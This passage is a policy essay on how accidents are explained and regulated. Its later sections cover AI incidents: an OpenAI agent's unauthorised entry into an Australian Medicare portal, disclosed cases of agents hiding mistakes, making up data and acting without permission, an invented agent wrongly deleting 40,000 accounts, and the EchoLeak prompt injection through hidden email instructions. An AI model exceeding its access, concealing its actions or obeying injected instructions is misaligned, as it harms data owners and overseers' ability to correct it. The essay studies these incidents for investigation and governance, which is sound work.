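In national surveys reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found that large majorities of Americans supported more spending to prevent natural and public health disasters, even when it meant higher taxes or less money for relief. This contradicts another common explanation, that voters want help after a disaster but don't care about preventing the next one. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their voters cared more about relief. If legislators underestimate support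 for prevention, a better public account of a disaster may change little unless it also changes what legislators think their voters want.

### Three obstacles to a causal claim

Laws often pass before the official account of a disaster is published. In 2009 Congress set up a commission to investigate the financial crisis. President Obama signed the main law in response, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010. The commission reported in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable, so its published verdict can't have caused the law. The report also didn't settle the argument, because the four members whom Republicans had appointed refused to endorse it. The order of publication is an imperfect test of influence, though, because inquiries hold hearings and leak drafts that can affect lawmakers before the final report appears.

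Politicians also decide whether to have an inquiry. Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system* summarizes a July 2026 review that criticizes British ministers' exclusive control over setting up inquiries, often into bodies they are responsible for. According to the review, ministers often order one only when it is "politically expedient" or when refusing would be politically dangerous. Pressure for reform is likely to be strong in the same cases, so public anger can lead to both an inquiry and a new law without one causing the other. Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that announcing an inquiry did not reduce the blame people put on the minister. Ministers may still gain time, but a survey taken on one occasion can't measure that.

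The third obstacle is the choice of cases. *Policy Shock* acknowledges that it covers crises that regulation typically followed. Someone who looks only at such crises will find new rules whether the disaster was described as inevitable or avoidable. Accidents that led to no new rules are harder to find because fewer people write about them. The fire at Lakanal House, for example, is well known today largely because of Grenfell.

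### The cases side by side

The table covers the main accidents from the previous sections, with one row for each country's response to Fukushima. "Before" and "after" are relative to the report that gave the main account.

| Case | Inevitable or avoidable? | Who had to act | Policy response | Before or after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flixborough | A coincidence, unlikely to recur | Regulator, ministers | Safety cases for hazardous sites | After, though preparation began before |
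| Three Mile Island | Inevitable unless named deficiencies changed | Regulator, industry | Better training, instruments and emergency plans | Partly before |
| Challenger | Closer to avoidable | NASA, president | New joint and safety office; satellites moved to other rockets | After |
| Chernobyl | 1986: avoidable by the operators; 1992: flawed design and poor safety culture | Soviet government | Modified reactors | Before the 1992 report |
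| Columbia | Likely to recur unless NASA changed; some risk built into the design | NASA, president | Retirement of the shuttle | After |
| Deepwater Horizon | Avoidable, but likely to recur without reform | Interior Department, Congress | New regulators and drilling rules; same liability limit | Mostly before |
| Fukushima: Japan | Avoidable, but inevitable while old habits lasted | Parliament, local leaders | New regulator; reactors stopped, then partly restarted | Regulator before, stricter standards after |
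| Fukushima: Germany | Impossible to rule out | Chancellor, parliament | Closure of all reactors | First closures before, law after |
| Fukushima: Britain | Avoidable, and very unlikely at home | Ministers | New reactors still planned | No change of policy |
| Fukushima: United States | Unlikely at home | Nuclear regulator | Orders on power, vents and fuel pools | After |
| Grenfell Tower | Avoidable | Ministers, Parliament | Cladding ban; Building Safety Act | Mostly before |
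| Boeing 737 MAX | Avoidable by crew and airline, according to Boeing after the first crash | FAA, Congress | Grounding; law on certification | Grounding before the final reports, law after the first |
| East Palestine | Avoidable | Railroad regulator, Congress | No rule on sensors or bearings | No response to the cause |
| Washington collision | Avoidable | FAA, Congress | Closure of a helicopter route; deal on a law | Closure before, deal after |

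In eight of the 14 rows, at least part of the response came before the report. Calling an accident avoidable also doesn't predict how much regulation follows, because what followed ranged from a new building regulator to no relevant rule.

Who had to act is a better guide to the policy response. As in the earlier comparison of preventable accidents, agencies and ministers usually moved faster than legislatures, although the American railroad regulator is an exception. Congress has passed a major safety law after only one of the four most recent American accidents in the table, the 737 MAX crashes, and it did so only after the second crash. Other cases also involved a second accident. Grenfell came after Lakanal House, Britain's stricter chemical rules came after both Flixborough and Seveso, and the shuttle was retired after its second loss. A second accident adds deaths and also makes it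 harder to argue that the first was a special case, so it may affect policy partly by changing the account.

The account may matter more for the kind of remedy chosen. Only two rows end with a government giving up the technology: the shuttle and Germany's reactors. In both, the official account attributed some of the danger to the technology itself. If the two abandonments had been assigned to rows at random, the chance of picking those two rows would be 1 in 91.

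That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Four of the rows concern the same accident, so they are not independent. Anyone who sorts the accounts today also knows what each government did, and someone else might reasonably sort some of them differently. Both governments also had alternatives to the technology, and Merkel had begun the closures before her commission existed. The table is therefore consistent with accounts shaping remedies, but also with governments choosing accounts that suit the remedies they already want.

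### A better study

A stronger study would start with a complete list of accidents, not just the famous ones. Researchers could include every accident that permanent investigation boards in several countries have examined since, say, 1980, and that caused more than a set amount of damage. These boards open investigations under standing rules, so politicians have less influence over which accidents get a report.

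Two people who don't know what happened afterwards would then read each report and rate it on the two scales from the tank-leak experiment proposed earlier, judging whether it presents the accident as bound to happen and whether it says somebody could have prevented it. Others who had not seen the ratings would record each relevant rule or law and its date. The researchers would count only changes after publication, and compare accidents with similar numbers of deaths, similar opponents and the same kind of body in charge. They should follow each case for at least ten years and check whether old recommendations came back after a later accident.

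If binding changes followed 30% of accidents with one kind of account and 50% of those with the other, the researchers would need about 90 accidents of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to adjust for deaths and opposition.

Even after politics and timing are counted, boards may write different accounts because the accidents themselves differed. An experiment could avoid this problem by using two equally accurate summaries of one investigation report. One would stress how likely such an accident was to happen somewhere, and the other would stress the decision that would have prevented this one. The investigation board would send each summary to a randomly chosen half of Congress, and researchers would record which members asked questions, sponsored bills or voted for them. With 535 members, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise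 in sponsorship from 20% to about 31%. Members and their staff would also talk to each other and read the news, which would reduce the difference between the groups, so a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

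## How have AI incidents been explained, and what policies followed?

After a reactor or an aircraft fails, people can blame its operators, its makers or bad luck. After an AI incident, they can also blame the system itself, because a system that selects its own actions can seem responsible. Blaming the system, the person who was supposed to be watching it, or the company that built it suggests a different remedy in each case.

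### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a 49-year-old woman as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. According to the police, the operator, who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, was watching a television programme on her phone.

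The NTSB concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's minimal oversight of the tests.

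The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). So the board gave two accounts. The operator could have avoided this crash by looking up. But people who sit alone in a self-driving car will sooner or later look away, so a crash of this kind was conditionally inevitable while Uber did so little about complacency. Visual Expert, a website on human error in accidents, objected that the board had accepted all this about Uber but still named the operator as the cause.

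Some evidence for the second account doesn't depend on hindsight. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test programme, warned executives by email that the cars were routinely getting into accidents, The Information later reported. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 runs. Bad luck is a weaker explanation. Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles, and American roads see about one death for every 90 million miles, so at the ordinary rate the chance of a death by then was only about 3%.

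The criminal case followed only the first account. In March 2019, eight months before the board finished, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, the nearest human to an automated system absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what it did. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island. An experiment published in 2020 by Edmond Awad and colleagues suggests that the public assigns blame this way too. Participants judged imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian.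 When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

Policy changed slowly. The board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require safety self-assessments from companies that test self-driving cars, and to evaluate them. The agency promised to review the idea and said that every vehicle on the road needs "a fully attentive operator at all times", according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. That reply matched the account that blamed the operator. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but it did not make the self-assessments compulsory. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, so Tempe was only one reason for it.

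Arizona's governor had acted much sooner, suspending Uber's tests eight days after the crash, before any official account of it. The suspension applied only to Uber.

### OpenAI's agent in a Medicare portal

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, seems not to have noticed its best-documented incident when it happened. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Academics use the portal for aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

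In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then searched billions of past agent runs for similar behaviour, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare case. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address the public uses to report security flaws. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later.

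*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released on 23 November. The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the case, another 29 before it emailed Australia, and nine more before the prime minister's office learned of it.

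Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public at a press conference in New York on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government. His criticism was fair, but the documents later showed that the government had also been slow. They also changed the account of the agent's visits to three other Australian websites, which Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had said looked "entirely normal". According to Information Age's timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which runs one of the three.

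The breach did not quite fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because OpenAI had at least six extra weeks to prepare an explanation and the prime minister's office had five extra days. During that time, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

### What Australia has done and what it has proposed

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review on the day of the press conference. The review's *Terms of Reference* covered whether Australia's reporting requirements, penalties and information-sharing arrangements were good enough, but not why the agent had acted as it did or whether OpenAI could have stopped it.

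On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. It withheld the full report that day, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, and published it later.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Urgent review of departments' outdated computer systems | The government ordered it in late September |
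| Security Direction from the Department of Home Affairs | Binding on government bodies, not on AI companies |
| Deadline for AI companies to report incidents | Proposal; the government plans to legislate |
| Regulator that can impose "significant penalties" | Proposal; legislation expected in 2027 |
| Independent safety checks by the AI Safety Institute, a government body | Proposal |
| New criminal offence for AI companies | An option that the review asked agencies to consider |

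The breach has not led to any new law that binds OpenAI or other AI companies. As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out, the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date. The third is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, which it can accept without committing to require reports. The ministers' announcement went further. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalize companies that do not "rapidly" tell the government about cybersecurity incidents.

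The steps already in force are the ones ministers could take alone, as was the case after the Washington collision and Deepwater Horizon. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported the order on old systems within a week of the press conference. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* links to news of the Home Affairs Direction. Both steps deal with the government's own weaknesses and would have made sense whoever had broken in, so they hardly depend on how anyone explained the agent's behaviour.

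### Rogue, unintended, late or likely to recur

Journalists, OpenAI, ministers and the review each described the breach differently.

| Account | Who gave it | Inevitable or avoidable? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "rogue" agent | News reports | Unclear | The machine, and perhaps its maker |
| "Actions we did not intend" | OpenAI | Contingent; OpenAI did not say whether it could have prevented them | Nobody in particular |
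| OpenAI took "way too long" to give notice | Albanese | The delay was avoidable | OpenAI |
| "More incidents are likely" | The rapid review | Conditionally inevitable | AI companies and governments |

"Rogue" is the hardest to classify. A rogue trader is an exception, so the word can make the breach sound like a fluke in an otherwise reliable system. To readers who expect AI to escape human control, it may sound like the first of many such breaches, and so inevitable by design. Either way, it draws attention to the machine. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, objected to the headline "rogue AI" in July, in coverage of an earlier OpenAI incident, and said in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) that the real story was "economics, geopolitics and governance".

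Albanese also described the agent as if it were a person, saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He still held the company responsible, so describing a machine this way does not necessarily excuse its maker.

OpenAI's phrase "took actions we did not intend" is probably true, but it does not establish whether the company could have foreseen the breach. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would enter this particular portal, but agents were already known to exceed their authority. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had asked AI companies about such incidents for an assessment in February and March 2026, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two that companies shared with it anonymously. In Stone's classification, OpenAI's account is an inadvertent story, in which a purposeful act had unintended consequences.

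Cybersecurity minister Tony Burke rejected that explanation in advance, saying it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing the computer to a gun, which its owner has a duty to check. On this account, the breach was avoidable even if OpenAI did not expect it, because the company should have found out what its agent could do.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* comes closest to calling such incidents inevitable. It expects AI systems to keep behaving in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control", and finds that even the companies developing them don't know the full extent of the risks. But it also recommends stronger incentives for safety, better reporting and fewer outdated government systems, which implies that people can make incidents rarer or less harmful.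 It resembles the Kemeny Commission more than Perrow in this, and in not proposing to give up the technology, which it expects to bring large benefits.

The forecast had some basis beyond hindsight. On 11 August, a month before the government heard about the Medicare breach, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, had advised organizations with online services to consider that AI agents might find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale" (ASD, 2026). By November, OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI company, had also disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

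Calling incidents likely could help either side in court. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. A company on trial could quote the government's own finding that such systems are hard to predict and control, and argue that no reasonable step would have worked. A prosecutor could answer that if nobody can predict what an agent will do, the reasonable step is to keep it off the open internet. The outcome would depend on which precautions the court thought reasonable.

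Such an offence would also reverse what happened after Tempe, when prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly.

### How much the wording might matter

In their experiment on road deaths, Goddard's team found that readers blamed the driver more when the sentence mentioned a driver instead of a car. Headlines about the Medicare breach differed in a similar way. Information Age's headline had an "OpenAI agent" as its subject, while ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) attributed the breach to the company. If the road result carries over, readers of the second headline would blame OpenAI more than readers of the first. The effect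 could be smaller, since both headlines name the company and agents have more independence than cars.

The two kinds of accident also differ in who can describe what happened. Journalists can visit the scene of a car crash and interview witnesses, but usually only the developer has the records of what an agent did. All 24 incidents on METR's list that came from public sources were taken from the developers' own publications, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. METR found that these often gave "very limited information", which made the incidents harder to grade. For many AI incidents, the main evidence therefore comes from a company that is also a party to the argument. The Medicare breach is an exception because the Australian government had its own records.

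### OpenAI's published incidents

On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published reports on six other cases of misbehaviour by its models during training or evaluation, including attempts to hide mistakes, made-up data and actions without permission. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting such problems. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) calls the reports the first under a new disclosure framework. The word "rogue" is the headline's, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026) uses a milder description.

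OpenAI also admitted that the AI industry had not solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Perrow observed that owners would most like an accident to be unique, and after the Lion Air crash Boeing pointed to the airline's repairs. OpenAI instead described its incidents as symptoms of an unsolved problem, which implies that such incidents are inevitable until the problem is solved. OpenAI may simply have been candid, but its account also spread the responsibility, because no single company looks especially careless if the whole industry has the problem.

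OpenAI did not disclose everything, however. From mid-May its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and the public learned of this only when outside researchers documented it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That may be a sensible rule for a company that wants to publish new lessons, but it is a bad one for tracking how often incidents happen, because repeats show that an incident was not a fluke.

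Outsiders also had limited access to information about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. But Fortune (2026) reported that the company set the terms of their review, which covered only about a week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

On 16 October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", though it found and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). With the six disclosed in September, that made ten in a month.

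With so many agents at work, even very rare failures add up quickly. Suppose that one agent run in a billion ends in a breach of somebody else's system. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in two billion runs is

1 − e^−2 ≈ 0.86

OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so an incident that is very unlikely for any one agent can still be close to certain to happen somewhere in the company. Nobody can calculate the true rate from the published cases, because they include only the incidents OpenAI recognized and chose to publish.

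The right remedy also depends on why agents misbehave. If an agent acts without permission because it is pushing too hard to finish its task, clearer limits on what counts as permission might be enough. Attempts to hide mistakes, which OpenAI's September reports also described, are harder to explain that way. If agents sometimes conceal what they do, developers need monitoring that the agents can't access. It would be sensible to do both while the cause is unknown. OpenAI's admission that alignment is unsolved is better than the confident first account of Chernobyl, which was wrong on several points. But it doesn't identify specific conditions for legislators to change, whereas the Three Mile Island reforms followed a list of such conditions.

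### Why the Australian case can't show that the account mattered

Australia announced a regulator two weeks before the government released the emails and less than seven weeks after the breach became public. Ministers had started work on AI policy before they had the review, so its warning may not have been what persuaded them. Albanese had announced a new Office of AI in July, before he knew of the breach, and the terms of reference mention national AI standards that were already in development. Information Age wrote that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, which suggests that the plan already existed.

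The prime minister also chose the reviewers. His own department led the review, and the terms of reference listed reporting duties and penalties as subjects for recommendations. If the reviewers had called the breach a fluke, they would have had little to recommend on either. As with Germany's Ethics Commission and Britain's nuclear inspector, the question largely determined the kind of answer the government got.

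Other events in between could also have strengthened support for regulation, whatever ministers thought caused the Medicare breach. In October the government took several websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a common programming language. OpenAI's later disclosures came in the same weeks. Ministers also had all the accounts available at the same time, so even a complete record of their discussions might not show which one persuaded them.

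The late email probably influenced one proposal, a deadline for reporting incidents, which addresses Albanese's complaint. OpenAI would have given him less reason to ask for one if it had written in June. But nobody disputed the delay, just as nobody disputed the loss of power at Fukushima, and ministers could have drawn the same lesson from the delay whether they thought the breach was inevitable or avoidable.

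Comparing countries would be more informative. The review mentions comparable incidents abroad, so researchers could look for governments that learned of a similar breach at about the same time but described it as a one-off, and see whether they proposed less. The Australian government does not expect to introduce its legislation until 2027, so the full comparison would have to wait until then.

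## How should AI incidents be investigated?

Australia's rapid review did not examine why OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, so the explanation has come mainly from OpenAI. An independent investigator could have examined this, but the method an investigator chooses affects whether an incident looks inevitable or avoidable.

### Where investigators stop

Every cause has causes of its own, so anyone who works backwards from an accident has to stop somewhere, and the facts don't determine where. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (not the Norman Rasmussen who directed the *Reactor Safety Study*) argued in 1990 that investigators tend to stop at a familiar kind of event that seems to explain the accident and that they know how to fix.

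Rasmussen also thought that where investigators stop depends on what they want. If they want to assign responsibility, they go back until they find somebody who made a mistake while in control of their own actions. If they want to prevent the next accident, they go on until they find something they can change. At Three Mile Island, investigators looking for someone to hold responsible could stop at the operators, which makes the accident look avoidable. Investigators looking for improvements would continue to the operators' training and the lost warning, which makes the accident look bound to happen until those things change.

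Investigation manuals can influence where investigators stop looking for causes. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals and found that each contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The causes that investigators found reflected the model, and those causes became the list of things to fix. But all eight manuals used the same general type of model, in which several causes combine and lead step by step to the accident, so the study could not show how much a different model would change the findings. Researchers could test this by giving the same evidence to several teams using manuals based on different models.

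The models used to investigate accidents can leave out causes. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which is widely used in aviation, has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and the organization's influence (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). None of these has an obvious place for a regulator that approved a bad design, which was part of the problem with the 737 MAX.

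### How aviation does it

Under Annex 13 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and countries should keep it separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. American law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Rasmussen's argument is one reason for the separation, because people looking for a culprit may stop investigating too early. Another is that witnesses probably say more when they have less to fear.

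The NTSB is also independent. It neither regulates nor promotes aviation, so it could blame the FAA for the Washington collision. It can demand documents and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers lend it engineers who know the aircraft, but it keeps their lawyers out of the investigation and writes the conclusions itself.

The board can't force anyone to follow its advice, so it tracks the replies. It rates a reply "unacceptable" if the agency disagrees, proposes an inadequate alternative or takes too long. In September 2026 it gave that rating to 11 of the FAA's 33 replies about the Washington collision (Shepardson, 2026). It also checks bills against its recommendations. In February 2026 it told lawmakers that one House bill would not carry out many of its recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The bill's drafters then took the board's technical advice on a new version, according to a statement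 by the NTSB (2026).

Tracking has not made the FAA require ADS-B In, but it gives the next investigator a dated public record of who knew about a danger and what they did.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts this system with public databases of AI incidents, which were inspired by aviation but have no specialist investigators.

### CAST, step by step

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who criticized both Perrow and his opponents, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats an accident as a failure to control a system. A control is anything that keeps the system within safe limits, such as a valve, a manager's approval or a law.

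An invented incident shows how the method works. A company that sells furniture online uses an AI agent, built on another firm's model, to remove duplicate customer accounts. The agent proposes deletions in batches and carries out each batch after an engineer approves it. One evening the order database is slow, and the agent's search tool returns empty results for 40,000 accounts. The agent labels them unused and proposes to delete them. The engineer approves, and 40,000 customers lose their order histories. The latest backup is nine days old.

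An investigator who stopped at the approval would remind engineers to check more carefully. One who stopped at the agent might recommend a different model. CAST has five steps:

1. **Collect the basic facts.** The loss is the customers' records. The hazard is that the agent can permanently delete accounts that nobody has confirmed are duplicates. The investigator lists the events in order, without judging anyone, and notes the questions they raise, such as why a slow database looked the same as an account with no orders.
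2. **Draw the control structure.** Managers set rules and budgets for engineers, who set the agent's permissions and approve its proposals. The model's supplier gives the company guidance, and a data protection regulator oversees the company. For each link, the investigator records which instructions go down and what information comes back.
3. **Ask why each part acted as it did.** The investigator assumes that people's decisions usually made sense to them at the time, and looks for the reasons.
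4. **Examine the structure as a whole.** Seven months earlier the agent had deleted 12 accounts in the same way. An engineer restored them by hand and closed the ticket, so neither the managers nor the supplier heard about it. Since then the company had cut the number of engineers approving batches from three to one.
5. **Recommend changes and check that they work.** The search tool should report an error when the database doesn't answer. The system should block unusually large batches and keep deleted accounts for 30 days. Each change needs a person in charge, a deadline and a way to measure whether it helped.

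The third step might produce this table:

| Part of the system | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It labelled the accounts unused | The search tool returned the same result for "no orders" and "no answer" |
| Engineer | Approved the batch within seconds | The screen showed ten sample accounts but not the total, and recent batches had been fine |
| Manager | Let the agent delete accounts permanently | The agent had only suggested deletions for four months, without any problems |
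| Model supplier | Advised customers against giving agents this permission | It could not see which customers had done so |

The investigator can also estimate the risk of another loss. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 batches a year, the database fails to answer during 1 in 1,000 of them, and the engineer misses the problem half the time. The company should then expect 1.5 wrongful deletions a year, and the chance of at least one is

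1 − e^−1.5 ≈ 0.78

If a reminder made the engineer miss only 1 in 10, the company could expect 0.3 wrongful deletions a year, and the chance of at least one would fall to about 26%. But if 200 companies used the same tool in the same way, they would still have about 60 wrongful deletions a year in total. Changing the search tool could prevent nearly all of them.

CAST has weaknesses too. It has no rule for how far the control structure extends, so the investigator has to decide whether to include, for instance, the investors who wanted lower costs. It can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody seems answerable. The evidence for it comes mostly from case studies by people who already knew how the accident ended, which makes hindsight bias more likely.

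### What an investigator needs to know about an agent

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's misbehaviour into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions or the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The paper uses this term to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind. In the furniture example, the search tool's ambiguous result is a contextual factor and the label "unused" is a cognitive error.

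Their example of why records are needed is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Public information does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. The remedy could depend on which happened.

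To settle such questions, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep:

- everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including any written reasoning
- what the agent did with each tool and what the tool returned
- the exact version and settings of the system
- a record of changes to the model's training and the surrounding software

Companies may not keep these records long enough. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach. OpenAI evidently still had the records, because the agent was its own, but they could have been deleted under a 30-day limit.

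The three groups concentrate on the agent, its tools and its surroundings, and have no separate place for managers. If Lundberg and colleagues are right, an investigator who used only this framework would tend to recommend better agents and tools, and might miss the furniture company's staff cuts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report form that also lists organizational context and gaps in governance as possible factors, and lets the reporter choose several.

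The field is far from an agreed method for investigating AI incidents. Definitions differ on whether an event that caused no harm counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents that caused harm, while California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt. The EU rule would therefore leave out many near misses, such as the 12 accounts that the engineer restored.

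Companies' own monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Who would investigate?

Under the EU's AI Act, providers investigate their own serious incidents. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report their findings, although a code of practice asks more of providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

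Most other countries have less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 cases where it found none. Australia and Britain each had only two, out of more than 40 provisions on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and publishes results, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that the country had no effective system for reporting AI incidents as of early 2026.

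Members of the US Congress have proposed both reporting duties and investigators for AI incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, objects that the bill gives the government no power to demand documents or testimony about the incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month, would require companies to preserve model weights and operating data for investigators, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Rep. Moran's office describes a third bill, which would send incident reports to the Commerce Department.

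Two later bills come closer to an NTSB for AI. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). None of these bills is law, and they will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

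In 2022 the United States created a similar board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, by executive order. It had no statute and could not compel evidence. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praises the board's 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service for finding root causes. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board while it was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. The commentary concludes that an AI board needs its own statute. One case is weak evidence, but the NTSB, which has a statute, has lasted almost 60 years.

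According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis has argued for copying two other features of aviation: keeping reports of AI incidents separate from liability, and having independent investigators. A proposal focused on cyberattacks, such as Markey's, might not cover the furniture company's loss, which did not involve an attack.

### Four working rules

Whoever investigates, the disasters and experiments in earlier sections support four rules for explaining an incident.

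| Rule | In the furniture example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| If you call an incident inevitable, say "given what?" | About 95% likely within two years, given the ambiguous search result and the routine approvals | After Three Mile Island, the government and industry acted on most of the conditions that the commission named |
| Give both the last avoidable step and the standing conditions | The engineer could have asked for the total; the screen did not show it | The first Chernobyl report blamed mainly the operators and was wrong about several rules; readers tend to imagine away the last odd event |
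| Record what people knew beforehand, with dates | The 12 lost accounts and the supplier's advice, alongside thousands of batches that went well | Fischhoff's and Kamin and Rachlinski's experiments on hindsight |
| Estimate how often it will happen again | 78% a year now, 26% after a reminder | The FAA's estimate of about 15 more crashes after Lion Air |

The evidence is strongest for recording what people knew, because it comes from experiments. Investigators should use documents, not memory, to establish when people knew it. The evidence for naming the conditions behind an incident is weaker, because some of the Three Mile Island reforms were already under way.

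Making an estimate is not enough. The FAA made one but kept the aircraft flying, and the public did not see the figure for a year. Investigators should therefore publish their estimate along with the assumptions behind it.

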